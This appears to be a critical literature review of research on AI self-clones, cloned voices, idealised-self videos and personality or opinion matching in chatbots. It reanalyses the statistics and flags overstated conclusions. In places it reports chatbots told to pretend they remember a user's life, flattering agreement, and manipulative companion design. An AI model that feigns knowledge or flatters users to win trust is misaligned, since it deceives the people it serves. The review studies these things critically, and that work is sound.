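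The second experiment dropped the audio and followed 31 people, 16 with videos and 15 without, who exercised at home for four weeks and uploaded recordings of each session. In the final week, the video group was ahead by 31 percentage points on wall-sits (p = 0.007) and 28 on crunches (p < 0.001). For someone who began with a 100-second wall-sit and 40 crunches, that would mean holding the wall-sit 31 seconds longer and doing 11 more crunches than a similar person without the videos. The true leads could be much smaller or larger, because the standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 6 to 56 points for wall-sits and 12 to 44 for crunches.

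The video group improved fastest early on, then slowed. By the last week, the two groups were improving at about the same pace, with the video group still ahead. The team attributes the slowdown to habituation, in which people respond less to something they have seen many times. This is plausible because each participant had only two clips per exercise. But someone who has already doubled her crunches also has less room for quick gains, so her progress would probably slow even if she responded to the videos as strongly as before.

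The team concludes that the videos "sustained" better performance, and it is fair to say that the video group was still ahead after a month. The team's own rule for a sustained gain also required significant evidence that the lead had not shrunk since the start, and neither exercise met that condition. The rule is too strict, however, since a lead that stayed exactly the same would usually fail it. The estimated lead was about 13 points larger in the last week than in the first on both exercises, although this increase could be chance.

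### What the participants reported

The questionnaire results differed from the exercise results. In the video group, enjoyment and perceived competence (agreement with statements such as "I think I did pretty well at this activity") rose sharply, peaked around days five to seven, and then fell back towards the control group's level.

A separate scale measured exercise self-efficacy, such as whether people believed they could exercise when tired or without a coach. The video group's scores rose gradually relative to the control group's, with a slight dip in the final week. He and colleagues conclude that the videos built "a more durable sense of exercise self-efficacy", but they report no significance test for this trend, and so few people were left by the end that it could be noise.

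In interviews, one participant said that the repetitive videos made them lose interest and suggested small weekly changes to the exercises. Another said that their enthusiasm faded once exercising felt like a task. A participant who thought they could achieve the body in the video through training reported roughly doubling their crunches but still finding the video's standard "out of reach". Self-discrepancy theory predicts this kind of frustration. The team recommends a video that stays slightly ahead of the user's current ability, which seems sensible but is untested.

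The team also proposes that participants gradually adopted the video's standard as their own, which kept them going after the novelty wore off. It cites the interviews and steadily rising ratings of how much people wished to be like the figure on screen. Taking the videos away for two weeks would test this more directly, by showing whether the video group kept its lead. The interviews also suggest a simpler source of motivation. A participant in each group described aiming for a few more crunches than the day before, although the control group had no ideal self to watch.

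### How much of the lead came from the videos?

The number of active participants fell from 31 to 15 over the four weeks, with similar proportions leaving each group. (An appendix table instead lists 17 finishers out of 32, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.) In the control group, those who stayed had started with much more interest in the exercises than those who left (4.62 against 3.40 on a seven-point scale). He and colleagues argue that this strengthens their result, because the video group was compared with unusually keen exercisers. The argument is reasonable, but it covers only differences at the start. If people in the video group tended to quit when they stopped improving, the results of those who remained would overstate the videos' effect.

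The second experiment shares participants with the first, so it is not an independent replication. Of the 31 people in the four-week experiment, 18 had already taken part in the one-week experiment and needed to complete only three more weeks, so their earlier results apparently count as their first week. The team found no significant difference in early progress between these 18 and the 13 newcomers, but a test on groups this small could miss a substantial difference.

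The baseline is also a problem. It was a single session on the first day, after the video group had watched its first clip. If the clip gave an immediate boost, as it did in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the later percentages understate its benefit. But anyone who had a bad first day would show inflated gains for the rest of the month, and in such small groups one or two such people could change the average. The team assigned people to groups by physical condition and does not describe the assignment as random, so differences between the groups may not be due to chance alone.

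The most important omission is a comparison group that watched a video of a stranger. Everyone in the first experiment saw a brief example of correct form before starting, but only the video group watched a fit person demonstrate the movement every day. That daily demonstration might have produced the group's entire lead, regardless of whose face was shown. The team could have tested this by showing the control group the original footage of the volunteers. Clarke and colleagues give some reason to think the user's own face adds something in a single session, but nobody has tested whether it still does after a month, when the user has seen the same clip a dozen times.

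The researchers paid participants 20 dollars for each full week they completed, which may have kept people exercising after the videos had stopped motivating them. Several participants also said that the exercises did not match their own fitness goals. A fitness app would not pay its users, but they would have chosen their own goals.

### Encouragement in one's own voice

Fang and colleagues' system, Emotional Self-Voice, produces speech instead of video. A user describes a goal she failed to reach or a habit she is struggling to form, and gives five adjectives for how her ideal self would face it. GPT-4o writes what that self would say, including hesitations such as "well" and "uh" to make it sound natural. For habits, it follows the template "I am a ... person", because earlier research found that people choose more consistently when they treat a goal as part of their identity. A second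 program reads the text aloud with emotion, and a third converts the speech into the user's voice, which it learned from about a minute of recordings.

The team tested the system on 60 adults in the United States, split into three equal groups. One group read the ideal self's response and heard it in their own cloned voice, another only read it, and the third received no response and imagined what their ideal self would say. Everyone considered both a past failure and a current habit.

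On average, participants in all three groups reported more resilience about the failure afterwards, and more confidence and motivation about the habit. The voice group had the highest confidence and motivation scores at the end, but the team gives no clear statistical evidence that the voice raised them more than reading or imagining did. The groups also did not differ significantly in how vivid, similar or likeable they found their ideal selves. The abstract lists goal commitment among the improvements, although its rise was not significant.

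Most of the benefit may have come from writing about a problem and picturing a better response, which all participants did. But the experiment could have missed a real advantage for the voice. With 20 people per group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Participants also started with average scores of 5.03 for confidence and 5.56 for motivation on a seven-point scale, which left little room for improvement.

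Participants rated the clones' similarity to the real voice at 2.9 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint, though the team describes them as similar. The messages also did not quite match the ideal selves people had described. Users asked for someone "disciplined", "consistent" or "organized", but the software tended to offer warmth and reassurance. Possible selves theory suggests that a voice that explained how to be organised would have helped more than one that only gave encouragement.

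Fang and colleagues cite an experiment with smartphone alarms that gives stronger evidence that one's own voice matters. People who heard recordings of their own voice completed more vocabulary exercises than people who heard other voices, even though they found it uncomfortable. Unlike the test of Emotional Self-Voice, this experiment included a comparison with another voice. It also measured what people did, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge they could not do in a single short session.

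Other designers want to use cloned voices in everyday life. *Mirai* (Fang, 2025) presents a wearable device that listens for moments when the user might need a nudge and gives one in her own voice. The demonstrations cover food choices, productivity at work and communication skills, but a long-term study has yet to be done. *InnerSelf* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects distress in a user's speech and answers in her cloned voice with a gentler version of her thoughts. If she says that she can't ever get things done on time, it might reply that she occasionally struggles with deadlines. The planned user studies of *InnerSelf* have yet to be run, and neither system offers evidence about self-efficacy.

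Dai and colleagues suggest that bone-conduction headphones could make a cloned voice sound more familiar. People hear their own speech partly through the bones of the skull, which is why recordings of it sound wrong to them. Such headphones might have helped in the fitness experiment, where some of the people who exercised with cloned audio found it funny or distracting, and one described it as unnatural, with long pauses. The headphones would not solve every problem. Another participant said that once you start exercising, "you basically won't think about it anymore".

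### Watching oneself give a better talk

In *Learning Through AI-Clones*, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2023) asked international students to give a one-minute talk in English, watch a video and then give a second talk. Fourteen watched a recording of themselves, while fifteen watched an AI clone with their face and voice deliver an improved version of their talk, without the repetition and filler words and in a standard English accent. Students rated the clones' performance as much better than their own.

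Both groups watched themselves, so this experiment tests the effect of idealisation rather than resemblance. Students in both groups became more confident overall. The clearest difference between the groups was in satisfaction with their pronunciation after the second talk. Students who had watched an ordinary recording of themselves rated it 5.70 out of 7, compared with 4.53 for those who had watched a clone, after adjustment for their earlier ratings (p = 0.003).

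The clones did better on measures from speech-analysis software. Students who had watched one used significantly fewer filler words and weak words in their second talk, while the other group showed no significant change. But when compared directly, the two groups differed significantly only in speed, at 115 words a minute for the clone group and 123 for the other. The researchers count the slower speech as an improvement, but with a p-value of 0.044 and so many other measures, the difference may well be due to chance.

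These results fit the idea that an ideal self helps only when it seems within reach. A student can leave out an "um" on her next attempt but can't learn a new accent in ten minutes. The experiment was far too small to establish this, and the team did not set out to test it, but a follow-up study could easily do so by giving some clones the student's own accent.

Zheng and colleagues also report that students were much less critical of themselves after watching a clone. The researchers had asked each student how she responded to the mistakes or imperfections she saw in her video. The software had removed many of those mistakes from the clone's version, so the students had less to criticise and may not have been any kinder to themselves.

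The team also compared clone users by their general outlook. Students who focus on achieving their hopes enjoyed the clone more, and said it eased their anxiety more, than those who focus on avoiding mistakes. However, the two groups' measured speech did not differ reliably.

*PresentCoach* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns a user's slides into a model talk, writing a script and narrating it in the user's cloned voice. The user then practises the talk, and an AI coach compares the recording with the model talk and suggests improvements. The team tested the software with 24 Mandarin-speaking students. They gave a three-minute talk in English, rehearsed for 20 minutes with PresentCoach or with slides alone, and then gave a talk on another topic.

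Self-rated confidence rose from 3.69 to 5.03 with PresentCoach and from 3.18 to 3.69 with slides alone. The team reports a significant difference in the final scores, but the PresentCoach group started half a point ahead, so comparing only the final scores overstates the software's effect.

The figures also contain errors. The team reports an average of 5.03 on what it describes as a five-point scale, which is impossible. The test statistic for the difference between the groups (t = 2.83 with 24 people) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.010, not the reported 0.014. Until the team corrects these figures, the result deserves little weight.

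Even with correct figures, the experiment could not show whether the cloned voice helped, because only the PresentCoach group had a coach. Nobody rated the talks either, yet the team concludes that its system improves "learners' delivery". The interviews give slightly better support for the voice. One student said that hearing their own voice speak fluently made that kind of expressiveness seem "truly within reach", and eight students replayed parts of the model before practising. A few students felt some pressure when they compared themselves with the model.

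### Belief, mood and performance

The table separates belief in one's ability, mood and measured performance, because counting every improvement as a gain in confidence would make the experiments look more consistent than they are.

| Experiment | Compared with | Belief in ability | Mood | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, exercise | The same kind of video with a model's face | Most rated their performance higher | Most enjoyed it more | Better on all six exercises |
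| He and colleagues, four weeks | Spoken instructions | Perceived competence rose, then fell back; self-efficacy trend untested | Enjoyment rose, then fell back | Ahead on both exercises |
| Fang and colleagues | Text alone, or imagination | Rose in all groups | Improved in all groups | Not measured |
| Zheng and colleagues | The speaker's own recording | Lower satisfaction with pronunciation, otherwise similar | Less self-criticism | Slower speech; no other reliable difference |
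| Chen and colleagues | Practice with slides alone | Higher, but with faulty figures | Not separated from belief | Not measured |

The evidence that an idealised self helps is strongest for performance, but only in simple exercises where trying harder immediately raises the score. A tennis serve or a violin piece would be a harder test, because effort alone does not produce good technique. Studies of speaking provide too little evidence to show that an idealised self improves such skills.

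The evidence that an idealised self improves mood is broad but not specific to AI, since imagining an ideal self also made people feel better. Mood and belief in one's own ability can move in opposite directions. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, one participant who heard their cloned voice said that thinking about a past failure had made them "feel worse", but they also felt "more capable" of forming a new habit. A single question about how helpful the system was would not have captured both effects.

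The results on belief are the hardest to interpret. In the four-week experiment, perceived competence fell back towards the control group's level while the lead in performance remained. Bandura's theory implies that stronger belief makes people try harder, so the two should have risen and fallen together. Belief may have mattered only at the start, when people were forming the habit of pushing themselves. The videos may also have worked by giving people a clear target, whatever they believed about their chances of reaching it. He and colleagues did not test whether the people whose self-efficacy rose most also improved most, which would have been a first step towards distinguishing these explanations.

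## Are people more engaged by a chatbot made in their own likeness?

In the main experiment on self-clones, people were on average no more engaged by a chatbot built to talk like them than by a generic counsellor. People who found their clone believable did report more engagement, and most of the evidence for self-clones comes from them. But comparing only those people with the counsellor's users would probably favour the clones even if the clones had no effect.

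### Building a clone from advice to a friend

Shirvani and colleagues wanted to copy how each participant comforts people without asking for diaries or years of private messages. They used Solomon's paradox, people's tendency to give wiser advice to others than to themselves. Each participant first spent about nine minutes consoling Andy, a bot that played a friend full of self-doubt about school. Participants had to send Andy at least ten messages, and the researchers built each person's clone from them.

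For the simpler of two versions, the researchers gave GPT-4 this transcript and told it to imitate the participant's sentence structure, tone, word choice and approach to problems. For the fuller version, the model first sorted the participant's support into three types: informational (such as advice), esteem (such as compliments) and emotional (such as sympathy). It rated each type as high or low in the early and late parts of the chat, and the clone then followed the same pattern. If someone sympathised with Andy first and gave advice later, their clone would also start with sympathy and move on to advice. The team judged that the fuller version reproduced people's habits of support better but their writing style less well.

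Both versions introduced themselves as the participant from the future, while admitting they were technically an AI. The team hoped participants would find it reassuring to talk to a future self who had survived their current troubles, and would attribute any differences in tone to the passage of time. Some participants enjoyed the idea. One asked whether they still had amazing hair, and the clone replied that "our charm doesn't diminish with time".

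The experiment randomly assigned 180 adults to the simpler clone, the fuller clone or a counsellor called Sam, with 60 in each group. Sam knew only the participant's name. Everyone consoled Andy first, so that exercise cannot explain any difference between the groups. But Sam did not copy the participant's style or claim to be the participant or to have lived through the same problems. Even if the clones had clearly done better, the experiment would not have shown which of these differences mattered.

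The participants were 42 years old on average and had mild mental health concerns. The team excluded anyone strongly opposed to using AI for mental health, so the participants were probably more receptive to a clone than the general public.

### Engagement with and without belief

The main measure of engagement was a questionnaire with six statements, each rated from 1 to 5, for a total of 6 to 30. Three statements covered cognitive engagement, such as whether the chatbot motivated the person to improve their mental well-being. The other three covered emotional engagement, including whether the chatbot "fits me as a person". That item favors a clone, which is designed to fit the person.

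| Group | People | Average engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Generic counsellor | 60 | 23.35 |
| All self-clones | 120 | 22.44 |
| Self-clones, users who found them believable | 64 | 25.2 |
| Self-clones, users who did not | 56 | 19.3 |

The paper does not give the last figure, but it can be calculated from the others. The 120 clone users scored about 2,693 points in total, and the 64 believers scored 1,613 of those. The other 56 therefore scored about 1,080, an average of 19.3 each.

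Overall, the clones scored 0.9 points lower than the counsellor, a difference that was not significant. The 95% range, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2.3 points worse to 0.5 points better. Half a point is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a sizeable average advantage for the clones is unlikely.

The advantage appears only after excluding users who did not find their clone believable. The remaining users averaged 25.03 with the simpler clone and 25.34 with the fuller one, and these two groups and the counsellor's differed significantly (p = 0.015). The abstract reports "significantly higher emotional and cognitive engagement" with self-clones and mentions believability as a "mediator", but does not explain that the result excludes nearly half of the clone users. The results section does state that the conditions did not differ significantly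 when everyone was included.

Even this favourable comparison showed no significant difference in scores on a second engagement questionnaire (p = 0.126), motivation to use the chatbot (p = 0.261) or acceptance of it (p = 0.060). The team still concludes that it has "robust evidence" of a positive impact on engagement, acceptance and motivation.

### Why the believers are the wrong comparison

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, so a later difference is probably due to the chatbot. Splitting the clone users by a rating they gave after the chat undoes that similarity. It is like testing a new running shoe by comparing the people who found it comfortable with everyone who wore the old one.

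People who called their clone believable may have been fonder of AI, less critical of themselves or happier with their conversation. The counsellor's group would have included similar people, but its average also counts people who would have rejected a clone. Attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, both measured before the chats, together accounted for about 18% of the variation in engagement across all three groups.

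A rough calculation suggests that selection bias alone could explain the believers' entire advantage. Among clone users, believability correlated very strongly with engagement (0.72). Suppose the counsellor's users had rated how convincing Sam was as a counsellor, and those ratings correlated just as strongly with their engagement. If scores were roughly bell-shaped, keeping only the 53% who found Sam most convincing would raise the counsellor group's average by about 2.2 points, to 25.6, slightly above the believers' 25.2.

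The clones may still have engaged users who accepted them and put off users who did not, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. Scores should then vary more among clone users than among the counsellor's users. They did, with standard deviations of 4.85 and 4.14, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

The correlation also does not show which came first, since people who enjoy a conversation may then rate the clone as more convincing. Shirvani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established cause and effect. "Mediator" is therefore the wrong word, because it means a step through which a treatment produces its effect. A better experiment would vary believability at random, for example by giving only some clones accurate facts about the user's job and family.

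In *Possible You*, a study of 209 people who explored careers with AI-generated future selves, people's sense of connection to their future selves also depended partly on how authentic they found the AI versions. If users rated authenticity themselves here too, the same doubt about cause applies. The study's comparison of one future self with several is more useful to designers. A single self encouraged deeper commitment, while several expanded people's sense of what was possible.

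### What broke the illusion

Participants rated their clones' believability at 2.84 out of 5 on average. The fuller clone scored 2.98 and the simpler one 2.70, which the team considers comparable. The "high believability" group includes everyone who chose 3 or more, so some of its members chose only the midpoint of the scale.

The team reports that the ratings formed two peaks, as if people either accepted or rejected the clone. This fits participants' comments, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the test assumes a continuous measure. Ratings restricted to five whole numbers can fail the test even when they have a single peak.

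In the chat logs, some people treated the clone as their older self throughout, while others doubted it from the start and tested it with factual questions. A third group began warmly but lost faith, often when the clone did not know about their career plans or current relationship, gave advice that seemed irrelevant to their lives, or refused to reveal the future. One participant said that if it didn't know about experiences they had had, "it's obviously not me". After moments like this, people tended to write shorter messages and avoid deeper subjects.

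The designers had made such failures likely. They collected no personal facts beyond a name, partly to protect privacy and partly because they didn't expect a short chat to need them. They also instructed the clone to respond as if it already knew the user's circumstances, and to say that it remembered if she said it should know something. A user who then asked for her partner's name would immediately find that the clone didn't have it.

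A better memory would help, but it is hard to build. *CloneMem* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing tests of AI memory rely mainly on past conversations between users and chatbots, which are too fragmented to represent a continuous life. A clone that knew its user's life well would also need far more private data than the ten or so messages these participants wrote to Andy.

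The clone's kindness was also a problem, because some participants found it more thoughtful and helpful than they considered themselves to be. One could see the appeal of a wise future self but wrote, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person." If this reaction is common, supportive clones will be least convincing to people who think badly of themselves, who may need the support most. A harsher clone might convince them, but it could also reinforce their low opinion of themselves. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk in a safety framework based on interviews with clinicians.

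However, people did not always want an exact copy. Clones sometimes used emoticons or phrases that the participant had not used in messages to Andy, and participants often responded well. The team suggests presenting the clone as still learning about its user, which would make early mistakes easier to forgive. It also suggests basing the clone on the user's present self, because some people found it hard to accept that they were talking to someone from the future.

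### What people did, and who came back

The software logs showed little sign that people were keener to talk to themselves.

| Chatbot | Messages sent | Words per message | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic counsellor | 13.2 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| Simpler self-clone | 13.5 | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| Fuller self-clone | 12.6 | 14.1 | 8.8 |

Participants had to send at least 12 messages, and most stopped soon afterwards. Users of the fuller clone, which was rated slightly more believable, sent the fewest. Because anyone who would have left sooner had to stay, the experiment is very weak evidence of how long people would choose to talk to a clone.

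About ten weeks later (three months, according to the results section), the team invited all 120 clone users to talk to their clones again, and 66 did. Their average engagement score barely changed, from 21.98 to 21.74. The team worries that the people who returned may have been unusually enthusiastic, but they had originally scored lower than the 54 who did not return, who averaged about 23.0.

The team takes the stable scores as evidence that novelty did not drive the original results. But the follow-up had no counsellor group, so we can't tell whether the clones held people's interest any better than Sam would have. Two chats ten weeks apart are also a weak test of novelty, because most people have had little chance to tire of something they have used once. The participants who watched videos of their ideal selves grew bored from seeing them repeatedly over a month.

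### The same words in one's own voice

A later experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Twin*, made a cleaner comparison. They built a system for practising spoken English that repeats what a learner says in better English and in a clone of her voice. If she tells a simulated barista, "I want one hot latte... medium size", her twin asks, "Can I have a medium hot latte?" The barista then answers the twin. The twin is partly a self-clone and partly an ideal self, since it sounds like the learner but speaks more fluently than she can.

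Twenty South Korean adults each tried three versions in random order. One rephrased the learner's speech in a clone of their own voice, another did the same in a neutral American woman's voice, and the third showed written corrections. Comparing the two voices tests whether it matters that the improved speech sounds like the learner. The experiment with Sam could not test this for its clones.

On a six-point scale, emotional engagement averaged 4.83 with the learner's own voice, 4.77 with the neutral voice and 4.03 with written corrections. Both voices scored significantly higher than the written corrections, but the difference between the voices was not significant (p = 0.64). Cognitive and behavioural engagement, also measured by questionnaire, did not differ reliably among the three versions.

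Learners seem to have preferred hearing their words rephrased to having their mistakes corrected, whichever voice they heard. One said that having every mistake listed "really hurt my feelings". Park and colleagues nevertheless conclude that using the learner's own voice "further amplifies" the benefit. Some learners described their twin as more motivating in interviews, but the ratings do not support that conclusion for learners in general. Based on the ratings, the learner's own voice could plausibly add at most about 0.3 points, compared with the 0.74-point gap between the neutral voice and written corrections.

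A small benefit remains possible, especially if the clones were imperfect. During development, the team found that a native speaker's speech converted to sound like the learner was often "too fluent" for learners to recognise as their own, and that cloning from an English recording tended to preserve the learner's accent. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants recorded their samples in English or their first language, so it is unclear how fluent the final voices sounded.

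### Making a clone of oneself

People may become more attached to a clone when they build it themselves. *Creating text-based AI clones of myself* describes a week-long study in which 12 people created clones of themselves with a web tool and kept adjusting them. At first they expected the clones to perform particular roles, but over the week they used them more to explore their own identities and form a relationship with the clones. They sometimes felt an emotional connection, but at other times the clones stopped being convincing. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people would have become just as attached to any chatbot they had spent a week designing.

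Even a good clone becomes outdated as its owner changes. In *Designing a feedback loop between a human and their AI clones*, Aoyama, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) studied a possible remedy, in which owners review their clones' interactions, reflect on how well the clones did and edit the descriptions that govern the clones' behaviour. Six professional science communicators took part over five days. If an owner likes her clone more after this work, the clone may have become more like her, or she may value it because she put effort into it. To find out which, a company would also need ratings from people who had not worked on the clone.

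*From Mirror to Companion*, a 2025 paper by Jessica Huang, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon, explored how people imagine using self-clones, including the clones' possible roles, values and risks. Participants completed stories that the researchers had begun. This method can reveal hopes and fears that a questionnaire would miss, and it lets researchers study products that do not exist yet. But people often mispredict what they will enjoy, so a story about a character who confides in her clone every night is not evidence that its writer would do the same. Yoon also worked on the experiment with Sam and on *AI Twin*, so much of the research on self-clones comes from one group and needs independent replication.

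### Engagement for what?

The experiment by Shirvani and colleagues used a single half-hour session, so it cannot show whether self-clones keep people from dropping out of mental health programs. It also did not test whether participants felt less distressed after the chat.

The questionnaires mix engagement that serves the user's purpose with absorption for its own sake. "The chatbot motivates me to improve my mental well-being" is about the user's reason for talking to it. "I lost myself in this experience", from the second questionnaire, could describe a helpful conversation or wasted time. Conversation length is even harder to interpret. In the follow-up, clone users talked for an average of 12.4 minutes, compared with 9.2 in the original experiment, yet the returning users reported no more engagement than before. They may have had more to discuss, or the clone may have taken longer to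 help.

Enjoyment can conflict with the user's purpose. The English learners preferred rephrasing to correction, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that learners sometimes don't notice that a rephrased sentence is a correction. The study did not measure how much English anyone learned, so the written corrections may have taught people more, even if they hurt people's feelings.

A company that earns money from attention may profit from a long conversation whether or not it helps the user. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that makers of AI companions can turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. They discuss AI companions in general, but a self-clone could raise the same problem. One participant in the experiment with Sam wished they could use their clone every day because it felt nice to know it was there. Another said they had sometimes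 been more honest with their clone than with their therapist. That honesty might help someone prepare for a difficult therapy session, but it might also give them a reason to skip the session.

A more useful trial would let people use a self-clone, a clone of someone else or a generic counsellor as much or as little as they liked for two months. Researchers would record who kept using the chatbot, but judge it mainly by whether people's distress fell. They would also need to follow up with people who stopped, since some would have lost interest and others would no longer need help.

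## Do people trust an AI more when it is like them?

People trust an AI somewhat more when it shares their opinions. A shared personality does little to raise trust, and in a large experiment introverts trusted an introverted chatbot less than extroverts did. A voice similar to the listener's own seems to help, though the evidence is weaker for exact copies. Nearly all of these experiments tested assistants that had something in common with the user but did not claim to be the user.

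### Early experiments with computers

Nass and Reeves argued that people apply social rules to computers, and Nass also tested whether people prefer a computer with a personality like their own. In 2000, he and Kwan Min Lee gave computer-generated voices an extroverted or introverted manner, without imitating the listeners' own voices. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) reports that extroverts preferred the extroverted voice in one experiment, and that people liked a computer more and thought it performed better when its personality matched theirs. The effect was weaker when the computer communicated in text.

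Later experiments had conflicting results. Katherine Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented theirs. In another study, customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when a service chatbot was about as extroverted as they were. Matching a health assistant's personality to its users' had no benefit. Rahman and Desai attribute some of the conflict to crude methods, because most experimenters matched one trait at a time and classed each person as either high or low on it. The experimenters also measured different things, including liking, purchases and how much people disclosed, none of which is the same as trust.

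### Shared opinions and shared personality

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) compared two kinds of likeness, in personality and in opinion, in one preregistered experiment. The researchers measured how extroverted 1,000 UK adults were and asked each for their opinion on one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, higher taxes on the rich, animal research, or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech.

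Each participant then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a chat model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Hidden instructions made the model extroverted or introverted and had it argue for or against the motion, with the side chosen at random. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I can trust the chatbot" from 1 to 5.

Agreement raised trust, with a standardised coefficient of 0.22. When the model's side fitted a participant's opinion better by one standard deviation, her trust was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The table shows estimated responses, based on the published regression results, for people whose opinions were one point from neutral on the five-point scale.

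| Participant's opinion | Model's side | Trust in the model (1 to 5) | Shift towards the model's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | 3.66 | 0.00 |
| In favour | Against | 3.18 | 0.32 |
| Against | Against | 3.67 | 0.11 |
| Against | In favour | 3.08 | 0.38 |

These people rated an agreeing model about half a point higher on trust than a disagreeing one, a moderate effect of roughly half a standard deviation. Participants also rated agreeing models as more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to. However, agreement accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

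The experiment had no neutral model, so it can't show whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it. Agreement also came with encouragement. In a sample conversation, the agreeing model, which was also extroverted, responded to a participant's points with "Exactly!" and "Absolutely!". Some participants may have trusted it because it made them feel clever rather than because it agreed with them.

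### Why introverts may not want an introverted assistant

A closer match between the model's extroversion and the participant's went with very slightly less trust (a coefficient of −0.07). Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model about equally, but extroverts trusted the introverted model more than introverts did. From the published figures, a person one point on the extroverted side of the scale would rate their trust in the introverted model at 3.56, compared with 3.17 for a person one point on the introverted side.

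Eder and colleagues suggest that people may like a partner who complements them. An introvert may struggle to keep a conversation going with a reserved chatbot, while an extrovert is happy to do most of the talking and may find the chatbot thoughtful. The trust ratings fit this idea fairly well. Based on the same figures, extroverts seem to have trusted the introverted model slightly more than the extroverted one.

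They also suggest that familiarity plays a part. Earlier research found that language models tend to come across as extroverted, so people may now see this as normal for an AI. That could explain why everyone accepted the extroverted model, but not why introverts judged the introverted one more harshly than extroverts did, since extroverts are presumably used to the same chatty assistants.

The chatbots' personalities also matched the participants' only roughly. On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the extroverted chatbot averaged 5.00 and the introverted one 1.27, while most participants were near the middle. Few introverts would have recognised themselves in a chatbot that reserved. The instructions also made the extroverted chatbot more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot that is only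 as quiet as they are.

The introverted model probably satisfied people less overall, too. Its average satisfaction score was 3.37, compared with 3.60 for the extroverted model. The paper's text reports this difference as non-significant (p = 0.064), but its regression table marks it as highly significant. With about 500 people in each group, the standard error should be almost exactly 0.064, so the text may give the standard error in place of the p-value.

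### Matching five traits at once

Rahman and Desai tested a more detailed match between user and AI. They asked 150 adults in the United States to plan a day trip to New York with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They set the assistant low, medium or high on all of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The assistant was reserved and flat at the low setting and relentlessly enthusiastic at the high one.

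The medium assistant had the highest average trust rating, at 5.79 out of 7, compared with 5.52 for the high version and 5.30 for the low version. Only the difference between medium and low was significant. One participant called the high version's personality "exhausting" and compared it to a teenage cheerleader.

To measure likeness, the researchers treated each personality as a point in five-dimensional space and calculated the distance between the user and the assistant:

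alignment = 1 − √(sum of the squared differences on the five traits) ÷ √80

Each trait is scored from 1 to 5, so the greatest possible distance is √80, and the alignment score runs from 0 (opposites) to 1 (identical). Users with higher alignment scores trusted the assistant more, with a correlation of 0.29.

Much of this correlation comes from differences between the three assistants. Someone who scores 3 on every trait has a perfect alignment of 1 with the medium assistant and only 0.5 with each of the others. In the experiment, typical alignment was about 0.72 with the medium assistant, 0.54 with the high one and 0.30 with the low one. The medium assistant was therefore both the most trusted and the most like the average person. People may have trusted it simply because it was pleasant and businesslike, which would appeal to users of any personality.

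Comparing people who used the same assistant avoids this problem. When the researchers controlled for the version each person used, alignment explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust. This addition was statistically significant in one test (p = 0.049) but not in another (p = 0.084). Alignment made no reliable difference to the other five ratings, including likeability and perceived intelligence. Rahman and Desai still call alignment a "key design factor" and warn that companies could use it as a "trust slider".

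They also sorted participants into three groups by how well they matched their assistant, and found that the "Well-Aligned" group reported the most trust. But 77% of that group had used the medium assistant, and 98% of the worst-aligned group had used the low one, so comparing the groups mostly repeats the comparison between assistants.

Based on these two experiments, designers have little reason to copy a user's personality. A moderate manner seems to suit most people, though matching could still have a small benefit.

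### Agreeable models seem persuasive but change fewer minds

In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people rated a model as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but those who disagreed with it moved further towards its side. After talking to a model that supported a motion, someone mildly opposed to the motion would shift by 0.38 points, while someone mildly in favour would not shift at all (see the table above).

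A model that agrees with a user has less room to change their mind, but the team doubts that this explains the result, because only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale. The team suggests that language models may be unusually effective when they argue against a user, and cites earlier research in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. It also notes that people are bad at telling whether an AI has influenced them.

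A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. People who express a strong opinion on a questionnaire tend to give a slightly milder answer the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. This drift would look like persuasion when the model disagreed with them and would hide persuasion when it agreed. By a rough calculation from the published results, the agreeing and disagreeing models would have been about equally persuasive if opinions drifted just 15% of the way back to neutral. That much drift is plausible for a four-question scale. A control group that answered the questions twice without a chat would have shown how large the drift was.

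However, drift cannot explain the effect of which side the model took. Among people who started with the same opinion, those who met a model in favour of the motion ended up 0.3 to 0.5 points more supportive than those who met a model against it. The models did change people's opinions, but participants' ratings of persuasiveness were a poor indicator of when this happened.

### Agreement with and without praise

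Agreement might also backfire if it looks like flattery. Sun and Wang (2026) tested this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, where 224 US adults discussed driverless cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Half then took the participant's side and gave only supporting arguments, while the others kept presenting both sides. In each group, some chatbots praised the participant warmly and the rest stayed neutral and professional.

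Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Took the user's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

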